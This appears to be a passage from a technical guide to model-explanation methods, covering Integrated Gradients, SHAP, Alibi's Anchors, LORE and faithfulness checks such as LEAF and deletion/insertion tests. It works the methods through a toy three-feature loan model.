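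Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley's method on the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is (0, 0), the instance is (1, 3), and the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the instance, where x₁ is always the smaller number, so x₁ gets all the credit. Shapley's method changes one number at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the last number is changed, whichever it is, so each gets ½. They write that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

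The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness is desirable because it gives meaning to the size and sign of each contribution. Completeness holds for models whose output is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere, which includes common neural networks. A decision tree's output is flat between jumps, so its slope is zero wherever it exists, and Integrated Gradients would return zeros.

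Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of its exact value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to compare the total with F(x) − F(x′) and add steps if they differ too much. Some libraries can return this difference as a convergence error; otherwise, the user can compute it with two calls to the model. For the loan model, 20 steps of their formula give A and B 0.2625 each and a total of 0.725 instead of 0.7, a convergence error of 0.025. With 300 steps, the error falls below 0.002.

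A convergence error near zero suggests that the software computed the integral accurately. It doesn't show whether the baseline was sensible, since the sum would converge just as well from a bad one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's score is near zero. A low score alone isn't enough, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that the model gives "elephant" a score of zero. If that picture were the baseline, the contributions would partly reflect the altered microscope. For text, they use an input of all zeros, which isn't a valid sentence but works in practice.

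The formula also always assigns zero to a feature whose value equals the baseline, because its distance from the baseline is zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel can never receive credit, even if the model recognizes an animal by its dark eyes.

The method has helped developers find faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, and found that several atoms had identical contributions even though their neighbours differed. The network's design turned out to treat atoms identically if they were of the same type and had the same number and kinds of bonds.

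### An exact sum does not show that the split is right

All four splits in the baseline table add up to 0.9. A split that gives A the whole 0.475 above the base value and gives B and C nothing also adds up to 0.9. The Shapley formula produces an exact sum for any model and any background, and Integrated Gradients does so for any baseline once the convergence error is negligible, so an exact sum can't be evidence for one division over another.

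Methods with weaker claims also pass the test. Saabas values, an earlier method for decision trees, are computed by following the instance down the tree and crediting each change in the average prediction to the feature at that split. If the loan model were a tree that split on A, then B, then C, the average would go from 0.425 to 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90, so A would get 0.125, B 0.25 and C 0.10. A tree that split on B first would swap the numbers for A and B, though it would make the same prediction for every applicant. The contributions add up in both trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* points out that Saabas values always add up, but violate consistency because they don't average over all orders.

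Methods that add up slopes along a path from the baseline to the instance also leave a choice, in this case of which path to take. Sundararajan and colleagues note that every smooth path gives contributions with an exact sum, as long as no feature turns back on the way. On the loan model, a path that completes A before starting B gives A nothing and B the whole 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by its simplicity and by a proof that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. These reasons support the straight line as a convention, but they don't show how the network combined its inputs. The researchers also say that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic that the network uses.

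A total that doesn't match the model's output is more informative, because it means that something has gone wrong in the calculation. A recent SHAP fix corrected offsets in the sums for certain multi-class XGBoost models (a popular kind of tree ensemble) on graphics processors. SHAP also has an additivity check that compares the total with the model's output, but the check has had errors too. Two fixes in March 2025 addressed its tolerances and a number overflow.

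There are stronger objections to the split than that other splits are possible. Critics who work with formal logic have built models in which SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### Breaking or keeping correlations

The value v(S) depends on which of two procedures fills in the hidden features. Drawing their values without regard to the known features breaks the correlations between hidden and known features. Sarpong and Commey call this the marginal, or interventional, version. The conditional version draws values only from cases that match the known features, which preserves those correlations.

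Suppose a bank's model gives a score of 1 to applicants with a steady income and 0 to everyone else. The bank's data also record whether each applicant has a pension plan, but the model doesn't use that column. Half of all applicants have a steady income, half have a pension plan, and the two columns agree for 90 percent of people. For an applicant with both, the base value is 0.5 and the prediction is 1.

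| Version | Steady income | Pension plan |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal (breaks the correlation) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional (keeps the correlation) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In the conditional version, learning that someone has a pension plan raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9, because most people with a plan also have a steady income. The pension-plan feature therefore gets 0.4 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, an average of 0.2, even though deleting the column would not change the model's output.

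One argument for the marginal version is that giving credit to features the model doesn't use is misleading. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature would want an unused one to get zero. Whitehouse and colleagues report another argument, from Janzing and others, that the marginal version corresponds to an intervention. An intervention sets some inputs to chosen values, regardless of what they would normally be, and observes the output. The marginal version is also easier to compute, since the conditional version requires estimating how every group of features depends on the others.

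The marginal version, however, evaluates the model on combinations of features that few or no real applicants have. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that combinations unlike anything in the training data could produce artifacts in Shapley-style explanations. In the pension example, suppose that the income and pension-plan columns always agree, and that a second model uses the pension plan instead of income. The two models give every real applicant the same score. Yet marginal contributions assign all the credit to income in the first model and to the pension plan in the second. This difference comes entirely from applicants who have one without the other, and no such applicants exist. Conditional contributions are 0.25 for each feature in both models. They can also reveal that predictions track a forbidden feature through a proxy, even when that feature's marginal contribution is zero.

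For faithfulness to the model, it is better to give a contribution of zero to any feature the model doesn't use, as the marginal version does. The conditional version describes the model and the data together, and readers can't separate the two from the chart alone. But when features are strongly correlated, marginal contributions depend on the model's outputs for unlikely combinations of feature values, and training may not have made those outputs accurate.

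Practice has moved toward the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, then assumed that features are independent to make the values computable, which turns the conditional averages into marginal ones. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, Lundberg and others later recommended the marginal version for its causal interpretation, and the most widely used packages now compute it. But the release notes for SHAP mention both an "interventional" and a "path-dependent" calculation for trees, and SHAP's *API Reference* lists several maskers, the components that fill in hidden features, with names such as Independent, Partition and Impute, so readers can't tell from the name SHAP alone which version a chart shows.

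"Causal" here refers only to the model's inputs and output. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, warn that SHAP scores do not imply causality. For example, no version of SHAP predicts whether an applicant who gets a steady job will also start paying her bills on time.

### Waterfall and force plots

A waterfall plot shows how feature contributions add up from the base value to the prediction. The base value, labelled E[f(X)], is at the bottom and the prediction, f(x), is at the top. Each row shows one feature's contribution as a bar that starts where the bar below it ends. Red bars point right for features that raise the prediction, and blue bars point left for features that lower it. The largest contributions are nearest the top, and when there are many features, SHAP merges the smallest into a single row.

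For the loan applicant, the plot starts at 0.425. C's bar goes from there to 0.525, the next bar reaches 0.7125, and the last reaches 0.9. Rounding the labels can leave a small gap between their sum and the final value. Here the labels, rounded to two decimals, are +0.10, +0.19 and +0.19, which add up to 0.905 with the base value instead of 0.9.

Only the two ends of the staircase and the lengths of the bars have a meaning. SHAP sorts the bars by size, and each length is an average over all orders, so the points where one bar ends and the next begins need not correspond to any application or to any average the software computed. Reading the staircase as a sequence of events can therefore lead to a serious mistake. For example, C's bar crosses the bank's threshold of 0.5, but the long account history didn't get the loan approved, since the applicant would have scored 0.7 without it.

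A force plot lays the same bars end to end on one horizontal line, with the base value marked on the axis. Red segments (positive contributions) are on the left, blue segments (negative contributions) are on the right, and they meet at the prediction. The red stretch is as long as all the positive contributions together, so it starts at the base value only when there are no negative contributions, as with this applicant. A blue segment would make the red stretch start further left.

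Readers can check either chart by adding the contributions to the base value and comparing the total with f(x). They can also add up the contributions of related features, such as all the payment-history columns, to get a total for the group.

### The scale of the output

For many boosted-tree classifiers, the axis of these charts is in log-odds rather than probability, because SHAP explains the model's raw score. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A value of 0 means a probability of 0.50, and higher values mean higher probabilities.

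A contribution of +1 in log-odds changes the probability by an amount that depends on the starting prediction. It raises a prediction of 0.50 to 0.73, but a prediction of 0.90 only to 0.96. If f(x) is below 0 or above 1, the axis can't show probability. If f(x) is between 0 and 1, it could be in either unit, so the reader has to ask or check the code.

The scale also affects the split. In log-odds, the loan applicant's base value is −0.291 and her prediction is 2.197. A and B get 0.945 each and C gets 0.598, so C's share of the difference is 24 percent, compared with 21 percent in probability. In probability, C adds 0.2 to every application. In log-odds, it adds 0.98 when it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, and 1.35 when it raises it from 0.7 to 0.9. C therefore interacts with A and B in log-odds but not in probability, although the model and the applicant are the same.

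For this reason, converting the contributions one at a time doesn't work. Someone who needs probabilities can convert the base value and the total, or run SHAP again on the probability output.

### The fields of a SHAP explanation

The object that SHAP returns can hold more than the charts show. SHAP's documentation lists 15 fields, and all except "values" default to "None":

| Fields | Contents |
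|---|---|
| values | The contributions |
| base_values | The base value, one for each output |
| data, display_data | The instance's feature values, and a more readable version of them |
| feature_names, instance_names, output_names, output_indexes | Labels |
| lower_bounds, upper_bounds, error_std | Bounds and a standard deviation for the contributions |
| main_effects | Each feature's effect on its own |
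| hierarchical_values, clustering | Results for groups of features |
| compute_time | How long the calculation took |

The three error fields are usually empty. The documentation for SHAP's permutation explainer, which works through random orders of the features, lists an "error_bounds" option that is off by default. Another explainer's page lists the same option, but on an abstract method, a placeholder for other code to fill in, so its presence doesn't prove that the explainer computes error bounds. Checking the result is quicker. If "exp.error_std" is "None", the object contains no error estimate, so a chart drawn from it can't show one.

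Software designers decide whether the output includes standard errors. In R, *permshap* computes exact values for up to eight features, relative to the chosen background data. With more features, it samples until the values are precise enough and reports their standard errors by default.

The object has no field for the background data, the masker, or whether the output is in probability or log-odds. The base value doesn't identify the background, because many different backgrounds could produce 0.425. The object also has no field for the prediction, but adding the contributions to the base value recovers it. To make the calculation repeatable, whoever runs SHAP has to save the background and the settings separately.

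The SHAP version number is also worth reporting because the output format has changed. Since version 0.45.0, released in March 2024, SHAP has returned a single array for models with several outputs, whereas some explainers previously returned a list with one item per class. Code written for the older format may select the wrong values. In a yes/no model explained in probabilities, the contributions to "refuse" are those to "approve" with the signs reversed, so using the wrong class would make every reason for approving a loan look like a reason for refusing it.

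## Reading an if-then rule

Alibi, a Python package that includes the Anchors method, gives an example rule for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 a year. If marital status is "never married" and relationship is "own child", the prediction is 50,000 or less, with a precision of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.13. So about 13 percent of the people in the data satisfy both conditions, and the model predicted 50,000 or less for practically every sample that satisfied them.

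### Precision and coverage

Ribeiro and colleagues define both numbers through the distribution D from which the tool draws its perturbations. Let x be the instance, f(x) the class that the model predicts for it, and A a rule that x satisfies. Then

prec(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from D among inputs that satisfy A

cov(A) = probability that z satisfies A, for z drawn from D

An anchor is a rule whose precision is at least τ, a threshold that the user chooses, usually 0.95. Nobody can compute prec(A) exactly for a complicated model and an arbitrary distribution, so the tool estimates it from samples and requires

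P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

A rule's precision is a fixed number, and the probability comes from the random sampling used to estimate it. With δ = 0.05, the chance of accepting a rule whose true precision is below the threshold should be at most 5 percent. If several rules pass this test, Anchors looks for the one with the largest coverage.

If an input doesn't satisfy a rule's conditions, the rule gives no information about the model's prediction for that input, which may well be the class named in the rule.

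### How Anchors searches for a rule

A row with 30 features has more than a billion possible rules, since each feature can be in the rule or out of it. Anchors therefore builds rules one condition at a time:

1. It starts from the empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. It makes a set of candidates by adding one condition to the current rule. Every condition must be true of the instance.
3. It estimates each candidate's precision by drawing samples that satisfy the candidate and counting how often the model predicts the instance's class.
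4. It keeps the candidates with the highest precision. This is a beam search, and the number of candidates kept is the beam width.
5. If a kept candidate passes the precision test and has the largest coverage so far, Anchors records it as the best rule.
6. It extends the kept candidates by another condition, and discards any whose coverage is no larger than that of the best rule so far. Adding conditions can only reduce coverage, so those candidates could never win.
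7. When no candidates are left, it returns the best rule.

Most of the computation is in the third step, because every sample requires a call to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this step as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler wants to find the best-paying slot machine in as few plays as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and a play returns 1 if the model predicts the instance's class and 0 if it doesn't. The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's precision. To find the best candidate, it samples only the one with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound exceeds the leading candidate's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. Candidates that do badly early on therefore use few further calls.

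The default settings in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, a reference page from the company that publishes Alibi, differ from those in the original paper:

| Setting | 2018 paper | Name and default in Alibi |
|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold | τ = 0.95 | threshold = 0.95 |
| Accepted chance of error | δ = 0.05 | delta = 0.1 |
| Tolerance when comparing candidates | ε = 0.1 | tau = 0.15 |
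| Beam width | 10 | beam_size = 1 |

The name "tau" is easy to misread because it refers to the tolerance in Alibi and the threshold in the paper.

The beam width matters more. With Alibi's default width of 1, the search is greedy, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a greedy search can't undo a poor choice. They used a wider beam in all their experiments because it is more likely to find a rule with larger coverage. Someone who keeps the default may therefore get a valid rule when a broader one exists.

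Numerical features need cut points before the search can begin. Alibi uses the quartiles of the training data by default, and Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* shows how it turns them into conditions. An income in the third of the four bins can give "above the first quartile", "above the median" or "at most the third quartile", and combining a lower and an upper bound gives a range. Because the cut points come from the data and not from the model, if the model's real threshold is 50,000 and the nearest quartile is 52,000, the rule will use 52,000.

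### The rule for the loan model

For the applicant with A = B = C = 1, we can work out every possible rule from the eight applications:

| Rule | Applications that satisfy it | Approved | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
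| B and C | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.125 |

The search first tries A, B and C on their own. A and B are tied, so no number of samples could separate them, but the tolerance lets the search move on. Whichever it keeps, adding the other gives "A and B", which passes. Adding C would halve the coverage without raising precision, so the search returns the rule "if A = 1 and B = 1, approve".

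C had a bar of 0.20 in LIME and a contribution of 0.10 in SHAP, yet the rule leaves it out. Precision depends only on whether the class stays the same, and this applicant would be approved with or without a long account history. So when a rule leaves out a feature, the class is determined, or almost determined, without it, but the model may still use that feature.

The rule also depends on the bank's threshold. If the bank approved at 0.8 instead of 0.5, only the application with all three features would succeed, so "A and B" would have a precision of 0.5 and the rule would have to include C. The LIME weights and SHAP contributions would not change, because they explain the score.

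A feature's presence in a rule suggests that the model relies on it but does not prove it. Ribeiro and colleagues show a rule for a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again. Its conditions are male, black, one to five prior offences, unmarried, and a crime not against property. They conclude from the prominence of race and gender that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions. The inference is reasonable, but the search can include an unnecessary condition because it accepts candidates that are slightly worse than the best. Deleting a condition and estimating the precision again tests whether the rule needs it.

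### Empty rules, long rules and rules below the threshold

Sometimes Alibi returns a rule with no conditions and a coverage of 1. Alibi's *Anchors* page explains that this happens when perturbations hardly ever change the predicted class, which is typical of very imbalanced data. If a bank's model refuses 97 percent of applicants, a refused applicant can get an empty rule with a precision of 0.97. The rule is correct but gives her no information about her own application. Raising the precision threshold to 0.99 would make Alibi search for conditions.

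A long rule with small coverage suggests the instance is close to the decision boundary, where small changes flip the class. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whose predicted probability of earning over 50,000 was 0.57. His rule has nine conditions, out of the twelve features in his record, and applies to almost nobody else. They suggest that a LIME chart may be more useful in such cases, though readers may still apply it too widely. Rare classes can also produce long rules.

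The third case is easy to miss because the output looks normal. Binning can make the precision threshold unreachable, and Alibi then returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that failed. Suppose a model approves incomes above 60,000, the top quartile starts at 52,000, and 60 percent of the incomes in that quartile are above 60,000. For an applicant who earns 70,000, the narrowest available condition is "income > 52,000", with a precision of 0.60. If the model uses only income, no further condition can help. Ribeiro and colleagues write that a rule matching the instance exactly is always valid, but a rule made of bins matches only the instance's bins, not its exact values. Comparing the printed precision with the threshold reveals the failure, and whoever ran the tool can try finer bins.

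Rules for different predictions can also conflict. If a new applicant satisfies two rules, one may predict approval and the other refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues think this is unlikely when the rules have high precision. If it happened, they would alert the user and perhaps raise the precision threshold.

### The coverage in Alibi's iris example

Alibi's *Getting Started* page prints a complete result for the iris data, a set of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. The rule is "petal width > 1.80 cm and sepal width <= 2.80 cm", with a precision of 0.98 and a coverage of 0.32. The output also contains the values for each stage of the search:

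| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Petal width > 1.80 | 0.645 | 0.207 |
| Petal width > 1.80 and sepal width <= 2.80 | 0.984 | 0.317 |

Adding the second condition raises the coverage, which is impossible. Every flower that satisfies both conditions also satisfies the first, so the full rule's coverage can't be more than the first condition's coverage of 0.207.

Readers can check the printed coverage figures against the public data. Seldon's *Anchor explanations on the Iris dataset* uses the first 145 flowers for training. Of these, 30 have petals wider than 1.80 cm, which gives the printed 0.207 (30/145). The other printed figure, 0.317, is 46/145, where 46 is the number of training flowers with a sepal width of at most 2.80 cm, regardless of petal width. Only 11 flowers meet both conditions, so the true coverage is 0.076 (11/145), about a quarter of the printed 0.317.

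A software error probably explains the difference. According to Alibi's change log, *v0.9.6 (2024-04-18)* (2024), version 0.5.6 of February 2021 fixed an incorrect coverage calculation caused by "incorrectly indexing a list". A comment beside the corrected calculation marks the right entry in a list of row counts as "first not last". The last entry counts the rows that satisfy only one of the conditions, which fits the 46. A second coverage error wasn't fixed until version 0.9.2 of April 2023, so the cause isn't certain. The page lists explainers added to Alibi in January 2023, so if the first error is the cause, the printed output was left over from an older version.

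Readers who have the training data can check any coverage figure with one line of code. For the iris rule, it is `((X_train[:, 3] > 1.8) & (X_train[:, 1] <= 2.8)).mean()`. Readers without the data can at least check that the values in the list of partial coverages never increase from one to the next.

### Precision on inputs that cannot occur

Alibi computes the coverage shown under a rule from unaltered training rows, but it computes the precision from artificial ones. To make the artificial rows, it takes random training rows and overwrites the features in the rule with values that satisfy the rule, taken from other rows. It leaves the other features unchanged, which breaks correlations in the same way as the marginal version of SHAP.

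This can make a rule longer than it needs to be. All 30 training flowers with petals wider than 1.80 cm are of the species virginica, and a model trained on them would almost certainly classify them correctly. The first condition should therefore have a precision close to 1 for real flowers, but the page reports 0.645. The low precision probably comes from impossible flowers created by the sampler. About a third of the training flowers are of the species setosa, which has tiny petals, and the sampler gives some of them a virginica's petal width without changing their petal length. The search then added the condition on sepal width, which cut the real coverage from 0.207 to 0.076.

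The opposite error, overstating a rule's precision, is worse. In a pool of 1,000 loan applicants, for example, 40 own a business, 36 of those owners have business debts, and no one else does. The model approves only owners without business debts. When one of the four approved applicants asks for an explanation, Anchors tries the rule "if the applicant owns a business, approve". It holds ownership fixed and fills in business debts from random applicants, 964 of whom have none. The rule's estimated precision is therefore about 0.96, which is above the threshold. But the model refuses 36 of the 40 real owners, so the rule is right for only 10 percent of them. Adding "no business debts" would raise the precision to 1.0, but Anchors would still choose the first rule because it has greater coverage.

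Ribeiro and colleagues applied their rules to real test rows from three datasets, using three types of model. Average precision ranged from 93.4 to 99.7 percent and fell below the 95 percent target in two of the nine combinations of dataset and model. These results are reassuring about rules on average, but a single bad rule like the one for business owners would hardly affect such an average. It is therefore worth running the model on the real rows that satisfy a rule before relying on it.

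In the same experiment, average coverage ranged from 1.1 to 28.6 percent, so a coverage of 0.05 (5 percent) does not indicate a fault. To describe more of a model's behavior, Ribeiro and colleagues select several rules that together cover as many rows as possible. For one model of re-arrests, ten rules selected this way covered about half of the test data.

For text, the conditions are words that must be present, and Alibi offers three ways to replace the other words: a placeholder for an unknown word, a similar word, or a word suggested by a language model. The choice can change the precision and therefore the rule. For images, the conditions are patches of the picture, and Ribeiro and colleagues filled the remaining area with another photograph. They call the results "admittedly bizarre", but found that the network still recognized a beagle underwater or with a human body. We can learn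 something about a model from unrealistic inputs, but the precision measured on them is weak evidence of the precision on ordinary photographs.

### What the Anchors output contains

Alibi returns an object with the explanation in "data" and the settings in "meta". Sorted by the four reporting states, the contents are:

| State | Contents |
|---|---|
| Displayed | The conditions ("anchor"), the precision and the coverage |
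| Computed but not displayed | Precision and coverage of each partial rule, and example inputs, all in "raw"; the threshold and other settings in "meta" |
| Field provided but usually empty | The random seed, which is "None" unless the user sets it |
| Absent | How the conditions would differ in another run |

The examples are probably the most useful part that people overlook. For each rule, Alibi by default keeps up to ten samples where the model predicts the instance's class and up to ten where it does not (the failures). In the loan model, the failures for "A" alone would all be applicants with a steady income and missed payments, which shows why the rule needs B. For the business owners, the failures would be owners with debts, whom a loan officer would immediately recognize as common. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_explanation* describes a function that returns only the failures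 when used with the option "only_different_prediction".

The four main fields of "data" (anchor, precision, coverage and raw) don't include the predicted class, which the code in Alibi's own examples looks up separately. Anyone who copies a rule into a report should also record the predicted class (the "then" part), the threshold and the Alibi version.

### LORE and counterfactual rules

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have led to approval, which an anchor doesn't include. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) describe LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations) in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. LORE returns a factual rule for the decision and also a set of counterfactual rules, which lead to the opposite decision.

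LORE begins by generating inputs similar to the instance, half with the same decision and half with the other. It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of inputs over several generations. For the half with the same decision, each input z gets the score

fitness(z) = [f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x]

where a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. High scores go to inputs that are close to the instance, get the same decision and are not mere copies of it. For the other half, the first bracket rewards a different decision. The population starts as copies of the instance. In each generation the algorithm selects the best, swaps some feature values between pairs, and replaces others with random values from the data. The experiments used 10 generations and 1,000 inputs. The result is dense near the decision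 boundary.

Next, LORE fits a small decision tree to these inputs and the model's decisions on them. The factual rule is the branch that the instance follows. To find the counterfactual rules, LORE takes the branches that end in the other decision and keeps those with the fewest conditions that the instance fails.

In an example from the paper, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 asks for a loan. The factual rule is: if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, deny. Four branches lead to approval:

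| Branch that leads to approval | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Age above 17 and at most 25, other job | 1 |
| Age above 25, other job, income at most 1,500 | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE keeps the first two, so the explanation is that she would have got the loan with an income above 900 or with a different job. (The paper prints "deny" as the outcome of both rules, evidently a slip for "grant".) LORE counts how many conditions must change, not how hard they are to change, so it treats a small raise and a change of career as equally near. It can also produce counterfactuals that nobody can act on, such as being younger.

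Both kinds of rule describe the tree, which may disagree with the model. Across the paper's experiments, the tree matched the model's decision on the instance in 96 percent of cases. LORE also builds a counterfactual input by changing the instance just enough to satisfy a counterfactual rule. On those inputs the agreement averaged 59 percent, so about two in five of the suggested changes would not have changed the model's decision. The alternative ways of generating inputs did worse, with 35 to 50 percent agreement. Calling the model once on the counterfactual input shows whether its decision changes, and it would be careless to tell an applicant "earn 901 and you'll be approved" without that check.

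A tree can also add an unnecessary condition to the factual rule. In the loan model, an applicant might have a steady income, missed payments and a long history (A = 1, B = 0, C = 1). If the tree splits on A first, the factual rule is "if A = 1 and B = 0, refuse". The missed payments alone are enough for a refusal, and Anchors would return "if B = 0, refuse", with a precision of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.5. The counterfactual rule is still right, because the bank approves when A = 1 and B = 1.

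### LORE against LIME and Anchors in 2018

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with both older methods on data about incomes, criminal defendants and German borrowers, using three types of model. They first checked how often LORE's tree and LIME's weighted sum matched the model's decision for the instance. LORE did better in six of the nine combinations of dataset and model, for example 0.94 against 0.83 for a random forest on the defendants. LIME did better in the other three, including 1.00 against 0.98 for a neural network on the German data.

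They reported that LORE had similar precision to Anchors, larger coverage and more stable rules. To measure stability, they ran each tool ten times on the same instance and calculated how much the features in the rules overlapped, with 1 meaning identical sets. For a support vector machine (another type of classifier) on the German data, LORE scored 0.82 and Anchors 0.32. For the same type of model on the defendants, LORE scored 0.71 and Anchors 0.70.

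These 2018 results come from LORE's developers, so they don't establish which tool is better today. LORE's neighborhood is also half approvals and half refusals by design, so precision measured there isn't the same quantity as the precision Anchors prints.

The paper shows the rules that LORE and Anchors returned for the same decision about one German borrower. LORE's rule has four conditions: a credit amount above 836, an owned home, no other debtors and a "critical account" in the credit history. Anchors' rule requires only the same credit history and a loan of at most 18 months. Both rules could be accurate, because different sets of conditions can each be enough for a model to make the same decision.

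## Checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model

LORE and Anchors returned different rules for the same German borrower, and the only way to tell whether either one matches the model is to compare it with the model's outputs. Some comparisons use numbers that the tool has already computed, while others need thousands of new explanations. The table lists the main checks, ordered from least to most computation, with f for the model, g for the surrogate and x for the instance.

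| Check | Formula | Extra cost | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared of the surrogate | 1 − Σπᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σπᵢ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)² | None | LIME bars |
| Gap at the instance | f(x) − g(x), ignoring the sign | None | LIME bars, shortened SHAP charts |
| Removing one feature | f(x) − f(x with feature j switched off) | One model call per feature | Bars and contributions |
| Deletion and insertion | Area under the curve of outputs as features go off or on | One call per feature for each test | Any ranking of features |
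| Sufficiency of one rule | Share of real inputs satisfying the rule that get the instance's class | One call per input | Rules |
| Consistency and sufficiency of a tool | Similar shares, averaged over many instances | One new explanation per instance | Rules, rounded contributions |

In the first row, πᵢ is the kernel weight of a perturbation and f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs.

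### Comparing the surrogate with the model

For the loan applicant, LIME's surrogate has an R-squared of 0.73 and a gap of 0.125. R-squared measures the fit across all the perturbations, while the gap measures it for this applicant only. A surrogate can have a high R-squared and a large gap, or the reverse, so both are worth requesting.

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi turned the gap into a score in *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021), which introduced a testing framework called LEAF. Their "local concordance" is

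max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|)

where g uses only the features that the chart shows. LIME's three bars score 0.875 on the loan model. SHAP always scores 1 when the chart shows every contribution, so its score is informative only when the chart leaves some out. With A and B alone, SHAP's total is 0.80 instead of 0.90, so its concordance is 0.90, against 0.775 for a two-bar LIME chart.

LEAF also measures "local fidelity", which compares the classes predicted by the surrogate and the model on perturbations around the instance. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the surrogate's approvals that the model also approves with the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves. On the loan model, the surrogate approves four of the eight applications. The model approves two, both among those four. The shares are 0.5 and 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

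Amparore and colleagues tried both measures on a random forest that predicts from personality traits whether someone often consumes caffeine. For one person, with charts limited to four of the ten features, LIME scored 0.762 on local fidelity and SHAP scored 0.375. On local concordance, SHAP scored higher, at 0.949 against 0.78. The researchers warn that local fidelity favors LIME, because LIME fits its surrogate to exactly this kind of perturbation. SHAP has no such surrogate, so LEAF had to build a linear function from SHAP's contributions, which partly explains the low score.

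A third LEAF measure, "prescriptivity", checks whether an explanation correctly shows how to change the prediction. LEAF finds the nearest input at which the explanation's linear function reaches 0.5, then runs the model on that input. In one example, chosen because it worked well, changing three features of a fictional patient lowered the predicted heart risk from 0.81 to about 0.49. In tests on 100 people from the caffeine data, the suggested changes were reliable mainly for linear and logistic models and poor for neural networks and support vector machines, whichever explanation tool was used.

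All surrogate scores also depend on perturbed inputs that may never occur in practice. Someone can build a model that misleads perturbation-based explainers by behaving differently on artificial inputs than on real ones.

### Removing one feature at a time

The next check goes back to the model. It replaces one feature of the instance with a neutral value, records the output, restores the feature and moves on to the next. AIX360, an explanation toolkit described in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), summarizes the results in a single faithfulness score:

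φ = −ρ(θ, p)

Here θ is the vector of importance weights, p is the vector of predicted probabilities after each removal, and ρ is the correlation between them. The minus sign is there because removing an important feature should leave a low probability. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

With zero as the neutral value, the loan applicant's probability falls to 0.4 without A, 0.4 without B and 0.7 without C. LIME's weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.20) and SHAP's (0.1875, 0.1875, 0.10) both get a perfect score of 1. Weights of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.25 would too, because a correlation ignores how large the differences are. The score doesn't show that A and B count only together, or that removing either one lowers the probability by 0.5.

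The name "faithfulness" also covers more than one procedure. Bodria and colleagues point to the AIX360 code but describe removing features cumulatively, without restoring one before removing the next. Removing A, then B, then C lowers the loan score by 0.5, 0 and 0.2. The correlation between those drops and LIME's weights is 0.11, although the explanation has not changed. Anyone quoting a faithfulness score should therefore state whether features were restored between removals.

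### Deletion and insertion tests carry their own assumptions

A deletion test removes features cumulatively, most important first, and plots the output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. With d features, and pₖ for the output after k removals, the area is

(1/d) × Σₖ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ) / 2, for k from 1 to d

An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores features, again most important first. The output should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better.

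| Order | Outputs in deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Outputs in insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.483 |
| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.383 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.383 |
| C, A, B | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.483 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.450 |

LIME and SHAP both rank A and B above C, but the order A, C, B gets the best deletion score. Once A is removed, removing B has no further effect, so the output falls faster if C is removed next. The insertion test gives this order the worst score, because A (a steady income) adds nothing until B (a clean payment record) is also present. Neither test is wrong about the model. Deletion favors the order that lowers the output fastest and insertion the order that raises it fastest, and these orders differ when features interact.

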